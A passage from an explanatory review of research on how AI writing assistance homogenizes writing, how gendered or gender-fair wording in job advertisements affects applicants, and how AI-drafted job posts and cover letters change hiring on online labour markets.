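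The team also tested whether rewriting removes information about the writer. They trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and is lowered by both wrong labels and missed cases. The last column shows the drop in score as a share of the classifier's original advantage over random guessing.

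| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The average fall of about 0.06 is substantial because the classifiers weren't very accurate to begin with. Rewriting removed between a third and most of what they could detect. Some of the information may still be there in a different form, and a classifier trained on rewritten texts might recover it. Human readers may also rely on other cues, though readers in the UK experiment by Röttger and colleagues also saw assisted writers as more alike.

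### Borrowed ideas

When an assistant supplies ideas as well as wording, the content of people's texts can converge too. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is an early demonstration. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each person to work alone, to have the option of requesting one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or to have the option of requesting up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

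Access to five ideas raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) by 9.0%. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on an earlier creativity test. Their stories caught up with those of the most creative writers, who gained little.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. The unassisted stories spanned 8.1 points on this scale, so these shifts are around a tenth of that range. Assisted stories were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unassisted ones were, which suggests that writers stayed close to the AI's suggestions.

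Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while the range of stories narrows for everyone. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* argues that writers who learn of the higher ratings have a reason to use AI more. They would need to be told, because writers with access to AI ideas did not rate their own stories more highly than the other writers did.

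Later studies mostly found similar results. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but significant homogenizing effect, which publication bias did not explain. A conference paper on the same data, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow bell curves, a random AI-assisted work would be more similar to the rest of its group than a random unassisted work is to its own group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

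The studies covered designs and visual art as well as writing. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few studies that compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also found a small loss of variety. Others suggested that people's ideas remain more alike even after they stop using AI, but de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary.

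### Where the convergence comes from

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tried to separate borrowed ideas from borrowed wording. In March 2026, they had 644 native and non-native English speakers complete the sentences "It feels like…" and "This is because…" about experiences such as living in a messy room. One group worked alone. A second received complete suggestions from GPT-4o. A third wrote the metaphor first, and then GPT-4o suggested ways to explain it. The table shows how similar the metaphors were to the average of the others in their group, so higher numbers mean less variety.

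| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors and explanations | AI suggested explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura conclude that variety survives when people supply the ideas and AI refines how they express them. The third group's result was almost guaranteed, however, because those writers finished each metaphor before they saw any suggestions for it. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, the writing within each AI group was more alike than the writing within the group without AI, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly in this respect. They interpret this as a convergence of style. But explanations of metaphors also contain ideas, so the experiment doesn't fully separate ideas from wording.

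Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested longer texts by passing each story through a chain of contributors. One planned it, the next wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Each chain was made up entirely of people or entirely of separate copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Readers rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories, but the AI stories were much less diverse. On a scale where 0 means identical, they scored 0.19, while the human stories scored 0.53. Two AI chains given the same prompt both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

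Putting one person in charge of planning made the AI chains' stories more varied without lowering their creativity ratings, and the stories stayed more varied through the later AI stages. Human revision at the end also added variety but made the stories less creative. Together with the metaphor experiment, these results suggest that people add the most variety when they decide what the text will be about before the model starts writing.

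### Whose norms writing converges on

The letters in the library example moved towards their own average, but a real assistant has a default voice, which may be closer to how some groups write than others. Sourati and his co-authors found that their classifiers more often labelled the writers of rewritten texts as older, male, Democratic, morally concerned and low in empathy. The age, gender and party classifiers were trained on speeches in the US Congress going back to the 1870s, so they are a poor guide to how readers today would perceive the writer of an email. But the errors tended to go in the same direction for all three models, so the rewriting did more than blur the differences between writers.

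*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on culture. The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Inline suggestions from GPT-4o were given to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random. The model's instructions didn't mention any culture, but the first food it suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

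Without suggestions, Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. With suggestions, this rose to 0.54. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of the unassisted essays and 83.5% of the assisted ones. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55%. The email task didn't ask about food or festivals, so this drop probably reflects how people wrote more than which subjects they chose.

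To find out which group's writing had changed, the team compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. The suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian writing. One likely reason for the difference is that the Indian participants relied on the assistant more. About 53% of their text came from it, compared with 42% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues did not adjust for this because they argue it is part of how cultures differ in using AI. That is reasonable for estimating the overall effect, but it leaves open whether Americans who relied on the assistant as much as the Indians did would have changed to the same degree. The comparison is also less precise than it looks, because it treats every pair of essays as a separate observation even though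 the same people wrote many of them.

The team's examples show the kind of detail that can disappear. One Indian participant writing without suggestions described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". A third, writing without suggestions, described chicken biryani prepared in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while a participant with suggestions praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

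Different people wrote these essays, which may explain some of the contrast. The assisted essays also included some detail. The Diwali one mentioned painting the house to welcome prosperity, and the biryani one named the Hyderabadi version. Few Indian participants chose the subjects the assistant tended to suggest. Christmas was the subject of 3 of 24 unassisted essays and 5 of 36 assisted ones, while sushi was the subject of no unassisted essays and 3 assisted ones. These numbers are too small to show a change in people's choices.

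Indian essays repeated words more than American ones when written without AI suggestions, but their vocabulary was as varied as the Americans' when written with them. The suggestions made each Indian essay more varied on average, even as they removed a difference between the two groups. Fewer mistakes don't seem to explain the wider convergence, because grammatical errors in the Indian essays did not fall significantly.

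### Evidence against a general loss

AI assistance can also increase variety. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), some participants developed ideas with an assistant that asked them questions, and their ideas became more diverse. The paper concludes that homogenization depends on how people interact with a model and is not inherent to the technology. People whose assistant had no special instructions also produced relatively diverse ideas, but some of those ideas ignored the constraints of the task, so more variety is not always an improvement.

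People can also make one another's writing more alike. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, stories in the all-human chains became less diverse over the two rounds of revision, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stories in the AI chains became slightly more diverse, by 0.024, but the human stories remained far more varied. In one human chain, the first draft strayed from the prompt, and the next person brought it back and improved its ratings. An editor who makes texts more alike may therefore also improve them.

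Varied instructions make AI writing less alike, but the available evidence doesn't show that they remove the sameness entirely. Dong and Yakura gave models the age, education, first language and other details of each real participant and asked them to write as that person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the most varied metaphors of the three models, with about 75% of the diversity of people writing alone. The models produced more variety when, for some non-native speakers, they wrote in the person's first language and then translated. Even so, the writing of every simulated group was more alike than that of the people who had used AI suggestions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, helped until about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish.

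In the same test, the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 were less than half as far from the people with AI suggestions as GPT-4o mini was. GPT-4o mini is also a small model, so its age may not explain the difference. More importantly, the models were replacing the writers, not assisting them. The experiments with real writers used GPT-4o or older models, so it remains uncertain how much current assistants make their users' writing more alike. Switching to another company's assistant may not help much. Dolan reports that when Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's.

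Another objection is that more uniform prose may help readers and people writing in a second language. Familiar phrasing is easier to follow, and an assistant can remove mistakes that distract from a good idea. Suggestions also saved time in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where Indian participants finished 35% sooner with them and Americans 30% sooner.

The metaphor experiment gives only limited support to the idea that AI helps second-language writers catch up. Without AI, readers rated non-native speakers' metaphors about as highly as native speakers'. When AI suggested the metaphors, ratings for aptness and explanation rose by 3.7 points out of 100 for non-native speakers and 3.1 for native speakers. Only the native speakers' metaphors became more novel. But a metaphor takes only a sentence or two, and help with English might matter much more in a ten-page report.

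The lost variety carries some information about the writer, as the trait classifiers showed, but not every reader should have that information. A job applicant whose letter no longer reveals their age or nationality may be better off, because an employer can't use the letter to discriminate on those grounds.

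## Whether the wording of job advertisements changes who applies

Job applicants can't observe a workplace's culture before they apply, so they may infer it from the wording of the advertisement. An assistant that changes the wording could therefore change who applies. Most of the research concerns gender, and it covers two features of language.

Gender-coded wording means using words stereotypically associated with men or women, such as "competitive" or "supportive", while gender-fair language concerns grammatical gender. Spanish employers traditionally advertise for an "ingeniero", the masculine word for an engineer, whoever they hope to hire, and "ingeniera/o" is a gender-fair alternative. The English word "engineer" has only one form, so results about Spanish or German grammar don't show how English speakers respond to "competitive".

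### Masculine and feminine words

Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) compiled the standard word lists in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, drawing on earlier psychological research. The masculine and feminine lists each have about 40 entries, many of them stems, so "compet" covers "competitive", "competitor" and "competence". They then used software to calculate what percentage of an advertisement's words came from each list.

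The team first scored 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for occupations dominated by men, such as plumbing and engineering, and 0.70% for those dominated by women, such as nursing and bookkeeping. In a 300-word advertisement, that is about three masculine words instead of two. Feminine words were about equally common in both. A sample of 3,640 student placements showed the same pattern, with masculine words at 1.12% and 0.91%.

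The researchers then wrote masculine and feminine versions of advertisements for the same jobs and showed them to students. In one experiment, 63 women and 33 men each rated six advertisements. In another, 118 women each rated one advertisement for an estate agent job. The table shows the women's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Women's rating | Masculine version | Feminine version |
|---|---|---|
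| Appeal, six advertisements | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| Belonging, six advertisements | 3.98 | 4.31 |
| Appeal, one advertisement | 3.86 | 4.34 |
| Belonging, one advertisement | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Own ability to do the job, one advertisement | 4.89 | 4.99 |

The wording affected whether women expected to fit in, but made no significant difference to whether they thought they could do the job. Men slightly preferred the masculine versions. In a smaller experiment, 43 students guessed that women held 43% of the jobs in the masculine versions and 49% in the feminine ones. When the researchers asked what had influenced them, nobody mentioned the wording.

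These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary wording. Gendered words made up 7 to 8% of the test advertisements, compared with about 1% of real ones. Gaucher and colleagues reply that job seekers read dozens of advertisements, so the total exposure may be similar. Repeated exposure could explain why some women lose interest in a whole field, but not why they would choose one vacancy over another when the advertisements differ by a single word.

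The two versions differed in content as well as style. The feminine advertisement for an administrative assistant offered a "great work/life balance", while the masculine one offered "impressive salaries". The engineer worked in a team in one version and "individually in a competitive environment" in the other. A woman who preferred the feminine version might therefore have preferred the job it described rather than its wording. The students also only rated the jobs and did not apply for them, and Gaucher and colleagues recommended that later studies measure behaviour.

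### Gender-coded words and real applicants

Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, measured job seekers' behaviour and found that gendered wording had almost no effect on it. They analysed about 296,000 American job postings and the 487,000 job seekers who viewed them. The job seekers sent more than 590,000 inquiries to recruiters, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. A posting one standard deviation more feminine in its wording had a 0.3% higher probability of an inquiry from a woman compared with a man. If the relationship is linear, a change of four standard deviations would make a difference of about 1.2%.

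A sample this large gives a precise estimate, but employers chose the wording themselves, so the estimate could be biased. For example, if companies with a poor reputation among women tend to hire consultants to soften their advertisements, the softer wording might attract more women, but the reputation would mask that effect.

The field experiment avoided that problem by assigning the wording at random. Castilla and Rho offered 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, a link to a part-time job as a research assistant. About 1,500 clicked it and saw a masculine, feminine or neutral description, with "John", "Jennifer" or nobody named as the recruiter. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on whether women applied.

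This experiment is weaker evidence of no effect than its size suggests. If half of the 1,500 participants were women, about 250 women saw each description. If about half of them applied, a comparison between two descriptions would reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. The participants had also shown interest before they saw the wording, and research assistance isn't a stereotypically male job. The case for a negligible effect therefore rests mainly on the observational data.

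Joyce He and Sonia Kang reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2025 research that replaced masculine wording with neutral rather than feminine wording. *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process* (Cheryan and Muragishi, 2025) gives the example of changing "entrepreneurial spirit" to "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas". One reason to avoid feminine words is that they may lead employers to expect warmth from women and penalise those who seem assertive, a concern Gaucher and colleagues had also raised.

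UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads* describes He and Kang's field evidence from two Canadian employers. At a large employer, women made up 41% of applicants for postings with below-average masculine wording and 34% for other postings. At an investment firm, the researchers rewrote one advertisement that ran every month. They compared 22 months of applications under the old wording with 10 months under the new, and the proportion of women relative to men rose by 4%.

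Applications from men rose too, mainly from men whose names are less typically male. He and Kang take this as a sign that masculine wording also deters some men. But the firm didn't alternate the two versions, so anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the state of the job market, could have contributed. In a separate experiment with nearly 700 people, the neutral version also seemed more appealing. This supports He and Kang's interpretation, but the experiment again measured only stated interest.

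Some words affect who applies because they describe the job. Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique (2025), in *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior*, studied 157,888 Indian advertisements that drew 6.45 million applications. Women made up a smaller share of applicants when advertisements used words that employers associated with men and that indicated frequent travel or unusual hours. An assistant that removed those words might attract more women, but it would mislead them about the job.

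### Experiments on grammatical gender

Platforms can change the grammar of thousands of advertisements without changing the jobs, which makes gender-fair language easier to test. *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023, revised February 2026) describes an experiment on Get on Board, a Latin American site for technology jobs. From April to November 2020, the site randomly assigned each of 2,535 advertisements to receive either its usual editing or the usual editing plus a gender-fair edit. Editors removed masculine forms where they could and otherwise gave both the masculine and feminine, as in "ingeniera/o". Applicants didn't know about the experiment.

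On average, the edit made no difference to the share of women among applicants. The estimated effect was −0.1 percentage points, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about 1.2 points.

The researchers then tested whether the effect depended on the other advertisements applicants would have seen on the page. They defined an advertisement's neighbours as those with similar job titles posted within three days of it, and calculated the share of neighbours that had also been edited. This share was random because the site had assigned every edit at random. In the quarter of advertisements with the lowest shares, where about 20% of neighbours had been edited on average, the edit raised the share of women by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 14.6%. For the other three-quarters, the estimated effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

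The extra women seem to have been new applicants rather than people diverted from nearby vacancies, since unedited advertisements did not attract fewer women when more of the nearby advertisements were edited. The site's scores for applicants' past success in hiring rounds stayed about the same.

The experiment found no overall effect, so a positive result in one subgroup calls for caution, especially as the paper's emphasis has changed between versions. An earlier version, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023), highlighted non-remote jobs in certain fields, but the revised paper finds no clear pattern for remote and non-remote jobs. The result for neighbours has better support, because the pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with advertisements posted a month or two later, which applicants couldn't have seen at the time.

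Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle ran a similar experiment in Germany, described in *The Gender of Opportunity* (2026). They changed only the job title on advertisements that a recruitment platform distributed to other sites, for example from "Entwickler" (developer) to "Entwickler:in". Across the 1,898 advertisements they analysed, from September 2021 to November 2022, the change had no significant effect on the number or share of women applying.

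In business and management jobs, however, the team reports about 50% more applications from women, from a base of 4.9 per advertisement. Clicks by women also rose by roughly 40%, and applications from men did not fall. The gender-fair title had no significant effect in marketing and sales, or in IT overall. Companies from other industries received more applications from women for IT jobs when they used the gender-fair title, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

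The 50% figure is very uncertain. It comes from an estimate of 2.39 extra applications with a standard error of 1.20, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no increase to nearly a doubling. The estimate also comes from a Tobit regression, a method for outcomes that often equal zero. A Tobit coefficient describes the change in an underlying tendency that, unlike the number of applications, can fall below zero. Multiplying the coefficient by the proportion of advertisements that received any applications gives an estimate of the change in actual applications. Women applied to about 71% of the advertisements in the whole sample. If that figure also holds for business and management, the increase is about 1.7 applications, or 35%.

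The team had planned to analyse the three job categories separately but hadn't predicted which would show an effect. With three independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The click data make a fluke somewhat less likely, but they come from the same advertisements, so they are not independent confirmation.

### What applicants may infer

Both teams explain their results by treating wording as a signal, a feature of a text from which readers infer something they can't observe. Women might infer from a gender-fair title that the employer is more welcoming than most. Bayes' rule shows when this inference would be worth making. Let $p$ be the share of employers that are welcoming, $h$ the share of welcoming employers that use gender-fair titles, and $l$ the share of other employers that do. After seeing such a title, an applicant should put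 the chance that the employer is welcoming at

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,l}$$

Suppose that 40% of employers are welcoming, and that gender-fair titles appear in half of their advertisements but only 10% of other employers' (invented numbers). Seeing a gender-fair title then raises the estimated chance that the employer is welcoming from 40% to 77%. If both kinds of employer used these titles equally often, the estimate would stay at 40%, however friendly the title looked.

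This would explain why the Spanish edits worked only where they were rare. When most neighbouring advertisements also say "ingeniera/o", the form no longer distinguishes one employer from another. Del Carpio and Fujiwara tested the idea by surveying 546 women who had trained for technology jobs. Each saw two fictional advertisements, one with gender-fair language and one without. The women expected employers that used gender-fair language to have a more inclusive culture, a better work-life balance and more women on the staff. The effects were much larger for the second advertisement, which respondents could compare with the first. As with the Canadian students, the language didn't change whether the women thought they met the requirements.

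Gorny and colleagues add that the effect depends on what applicants already believe. If women expect almost every IT company to be unwelcoming, a gender-fair colon in the job title may not persuade them otherwise. If they already expect a marketing department to be welcoming, the colon adds little information. Business and management would fall between the two. The signal must also be credible, and the team has some evidence that it is. In a study of 178 people with hiring experience, those who supported gender equality more strongly were more likely to choose gender-fair titles.

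The same account may explain why gender-coded words seem to matter so little, though the studies were not designed to test this. Real advertisements differ by about one masculine word in 300. Welcoming and unwelcoming employers therefore probably use "determined" almost equally often, so an applicant who ignored the word would lose very little information.

But the signalling account can be made to fit many patterns after the fact. If the German effect had appeared only in IT, one could have argued that women there had the most to learn from the title. The Spanish experiment did find an effect in technology, in a region where women make up only 7% of the technology workforce. This is some evidence against the idea that beliefs about such fields are too pessimistic to shift. There is better evidence that contrast matters than that signals work best when beliefs fall in a middle range.

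### How AI systems word job advertisements

Existing advertisements associate some jobs with masculine words. *Language in job advertisements*, a study of 28.6 million British advertisements from 2018 to 2023, found that wording and the make-up of the workforce influence each other. An assistant trained on such advertisements might therefore describe engineers in the same terms employers have used before.

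Yanni's *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student research poster, reports a much stronger pattern. It uses the lists by Gaucher and colleagues to compare advertisements written by GPT-4 with human-written ones from Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models.

| Source | Masculine-coded | Feminine-coded | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 839 human advertisements | 15.1% | 15.5% | 69.4% |
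| 836 GPT-4 advertisements | 78.5% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

This contrast is doubtful, partly because the poster doesn't show that the two sets covered the same occupations. A set with more ads for analysts and managers would contain more masculine words whoever wrote it. The original list includes "analy" as a masculine stem, so every mention of a data analyst counts as masculine wording.

Yanni also excluded the heading "Responsibilities:" from the GPT-4 advertisements to avoid distorting the results, although "respon" is a feminine stem on the original list. For example, the invented advertisement "Responsibilities: analyse sales data and support clients" contains two feminine words ("responsibilities" and "support") and one masculine word ("analyse"). Removing the heading leaves one of each, which changes the advertisement from feminine-coded to neutral if the classification depends on which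 list supplies more words.

A larger problem may be that the analysis matched word stems only in the AI-written advertisements, which would make the human ones look far more neutral than they are. The poster's examples of frequent words in the human advertisements ("active", "superior", "confident", "interpersonal", "kind" and "honest") are all complete words on the original list. Most of the examples from GPT-4, such as "analytical", "decisions", "competitor" and "responsible", count only if the software also matches stems. It would be odd if "leadership", "competitive" and "support" were rare in 839 real advertisements, yet none is among the human examples. The poster doesn't contain enough detail to confirm the problem, but its figures are not a safe basis for saying that AI makes job advertisements more masculine.

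*Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) used about 160,000 advertisements to compare four commercial tools on the German market that detect gendered wording. The tools drew on the same psychological research but differed in how they assessed the risk of excluding applicants. A sound audit of AI writing assistants would have a model write advertisements for vacancies that employers had already advertised, score both versions with the same software, and check whether the result holds with a second word list.

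### When a model matches people to jobs

Wording could also affect who applies before any applicant reads the advertisement, because recruitment sites use AI to recommend vacancies. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how well jobs suited candidates. The candidates' profiles were identical except for gender. Half of the 40 invented postings used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

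| Candidate | Agentic postings | Communal postings |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference between the two kinds of posting was statistically significant for women but not for men, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as an agentic-language penalty for women. However, the models gave women and men nearly the same scores for agentic postings. The gap was wider for communal postings, which the models rated as a better match for women than for men.

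The postings also advertised different jobs. The agentic titles included Regional Director, and the communal ones included Patient Care Coordinator. Hiding the titles reduced the gap for women only slightly, to 0.69 points, but the descriptions probably still revealed the kind of work. The models may have been matching women to caring jobs instead of responding to the style. A better test would describe one job in both styles, as Gaucher and colleagues tried to do. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The researchers also told them each candidate's gender, which a real recommendation system might not know.

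When the same models played job seekers, the wording did not significantly change how much interest the female characters expressed. These results differed from those for the simulated recruiters, and neither set can replace data on real people.

### If most employers use the same assistant

An assistant could weaken the signal in a job advertisement by giving every employer the same wording. This is an inference from the signalling account, not an experimental result. In the earlier example, 40% of employers are welcoming. Suppose an assistant writes gender-fair titles for everyone who uses it, welcoming and unwelcoming employers adopt it at the same rate, and employers who don't use it write as before.

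| Employers using the assistant | Chance that an employer is welcoming, given a gender-fair title | Chance given a traditional title |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 27% |
| 50% | 48% | 27% |
| 80% | 42% | 27% |
| All | 40% | no such titles remain |

Once most employers use the assistant, applicants can infer almost nothing about an employer from a gender-fair title. A traditional title remains as bad a sign as before, because only employers who write their own titles still use one. An employer who adopts the assistant late therefore benefits mainly by not looking worse than the others. If the assistant instead filled every advertisement with masculine words, applicants could infer less about an employer from those words, but an employer who removed them would still stand out.

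Widespread use might still matter if wording works in other ways. Reading "ingeniera" may bring a female engineer to mind however common the form is, and years of such advertisements might change how people picture the occupation. Del Carpio and Fujiwara acknowledge that their roughly seven-month experiment could not detect long-term effects. And if a matching system ranked women below men whenever a posting contained agentic words, putting those words in every posting would spread the disadvantage to every vacancy.

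No published study appears to have measured how AI-written wording affects the gender mix of real applicants. The field experiment on AI-drafted job posts comes closest, but it mainly measured whether employers filled their vacancies. A job site could test the effect by randomly giving some employers the assistant's default draft and others a draft with neutral wording, while a third group wrote their own. It would also need to vary how many neighbouring advertisements came from the assistant, since an effect found in a small trial might disappear once every employer had the tool.

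The Spanish experiment, with 2,201 advertisements in its main analysis, had an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 1.9 percentage points in the share of women. Detecting a change of one percentage point with the same reliability would require about 8,200 advertisements to compare two groups, and more to compare three.

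## What AI drafting does to job posts, résumés and reference letters

Job seekers also read a job post for signs that the employer intends to hire. A long, specific post takes time to write, so employers who only want to see who might apply rarely write one. An AI assistant removes most of that effort. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) tested how this affects a labour market.

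### An experiment with AI-drafted job posts

The experiment took place in June and July 2023 on a large online market for remote work, such as programming and copy-editing. The site offered a random group of new employers an AI-written first draft. Those who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a post that they could edit. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an early version of the paper, reports a sample of 181,962 employers, who published 50,125 posts. About 75% of the employers who were offered a draft accepted, and most made no edits, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

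| Effect of offering an AI draft | 2024 draft | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an employer publishes a post | +20% | +19% |
| Time spent writing | −40% | −44% |
| Chance that a post leads to a hire | −18% | −15% |
| Total number of hires | no difference | no increase |

The explanation changed more than the numbers did between the 2024 draft and the latest version. The draft emphasised that employers who relied on the AI put in less effort and described the job less precisely, so they were less likely to attract someone suitable. The latest version puts more weight on the extra posts, which came from employers with less intention of hiring, and on the time job seekers wasted on those posts.

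The 2024 draft also argued that the tool reduced hiring by employers who would have posted anyway. The totals alone don't establish this. Suppose that 100 posts normally lead to 40 hires (an invented figure), and that with the tool there are 119 posts and still 40 hires. The hiring rate falls from 40% to about 34%, a drop of 16%. If the 19 extra employers hired nobody, the original 100 lost no hires. If the extra posts led to four of the 40 hires, the original 100 lost four. Nobody can tell which posts were the extra ones, so the case that the tool harmed employers who would have posted anyway depends on other evidence, mainly that the posts became less informative.

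### How a generic post hides the employer's intentions

One employer asked for someone to build an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The AI draft repeated the request and added five requirements that would fit nearly any data job: strong knowledge of Excel, the ability to work with large data sets, research skills, attention to detail and time management. Everything specific in the post came from the employer's request. If the employer had written a longer post, it might have named the publications or explained what the database was for.

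The drafts also made short posts longer and very long ones shorter, so the median word count rose by 60% although the average barely changed. Among employers without the tool, those who spent more time on a post usually wrote a longer one and received more applications. AI-drafted posts were all of similar length, and those that had taken employers the least time attracted more applicants.

Job seekers waste more applications when they can't tell serious employers from merely curious ones. In a hypothetical market, serious employers hire someone for 60% of their posts, and curious ones for 10%. If only serious employers write long posts, a job seeker who answers ten long posts can expect six of them to lead to a hire. If every post looks alike and half come from curious employers, the expected number falls to 3.5.

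Wiles and Horton estimate that the resulting welfare loss per post was six times the value of the time employers saved. A separate rough calculation suggests that this is plausible. Employers without the tool spent about eight minutes on a post, so a 44% saving is about 3.5 minutes. The 2024 draft reports 106,565 additional applications to employers with the tool. If half the employers had access, that is about four for each post those employers published. Assuming each application took five minutes, job seekers spent about 20 more minutes per post, nearly six times what the employer saved, and as a group they got no more jobs.

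The ratio depends heavily on how long an application takes. If job seekers also used AI and needed only one minute per application, their extra time would be about four minutes, slightly more than the employer would save. But employers would then probably have more applications to read.

Wiles proposes charging employers between ten cents and a dollar to use the tool, so that people with no intention of hiring would be less likely to post. A fee might make posting a sign of serious intent again, but it wouldn't bring back the missing detail, because a serious employer could pay it and still publish the generic draft.

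### Correcting text instead of generating it

The résumé experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton had a better result with a much more limited tool. In June and July 2021, a similar online market gave half of 480,948 new job seekers software that suggested corrections to their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site. The software also advised on word choice and tone, but it could not write a paragraph or respond to a prompt.

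Employers hired people from the assisted group 8% more often in their first month, and those hired earned 10% more per hour. The higher pay seems to reflect which workers employers chose, since the assisted group didn't ask for higher wages or send more applications. Employers' private ratings, the hours of work they gave and their rehiring didn't fall significantly, which suggests they weren't disappointed.

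The software could work only with what the applicant had written. If a designer typed "I has five year experience in logos", the corrected version would still mention five years and logos but would be easier for an employer to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given only a sentence or two about the job, so it had to fill the rest of the post with details that are true of many jobs. This suggests that correcting a person's own sentences preserves more information than generating new ones. Röttger and colleagues' work on political paragraphs is consistent with this, since readers' impressions changed least when the model started from the writer's full text.

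However, the two experiments are hard to compare because the tools differed in whom they brought in. Everyone who joined the site needed a profile, so the résumé software didn't bring in people who had little interest in working. The drafting tool did bring in employers who would otherwise have given up, so some of the harm may come from easier posting rather than from generated text. A site could separate these effects by offering some employers a proofreader and others a full draft.

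### When every cover letter fits the job

A cover letter tailored to the vacancy can be a signal in the sense the economist Michael Spence described in 1973. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tailored letter improves an applicant's prospects by £4, and that writing it takes £2 worth of time for a well-suited applicant and £6 worth for a poorly suited one. Only the well-suited applicant will write one, so employers can use the letter to tell the two apart. If an AI assistant cuts the time to almost nothing, both applicants will send one and employers will learn nothing from it.

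In April 2023, Freelancer.com, another online labour market, introduced a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. Only workers on certain paid plans had it, and employers couldn't see who used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from 2023 for programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by how much a letter's words overlapped with the job description's, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.

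Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average had about a 17% better chance of winning the job. The average chance was 0.59%, because a typical job attracted about 51 applications. Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations compared with workers who lacked it, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. People who had previously sent generic letters gained the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, by about 5%. But this result depends on the assumption that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend, and small departures from that assumption make the gain disappear.

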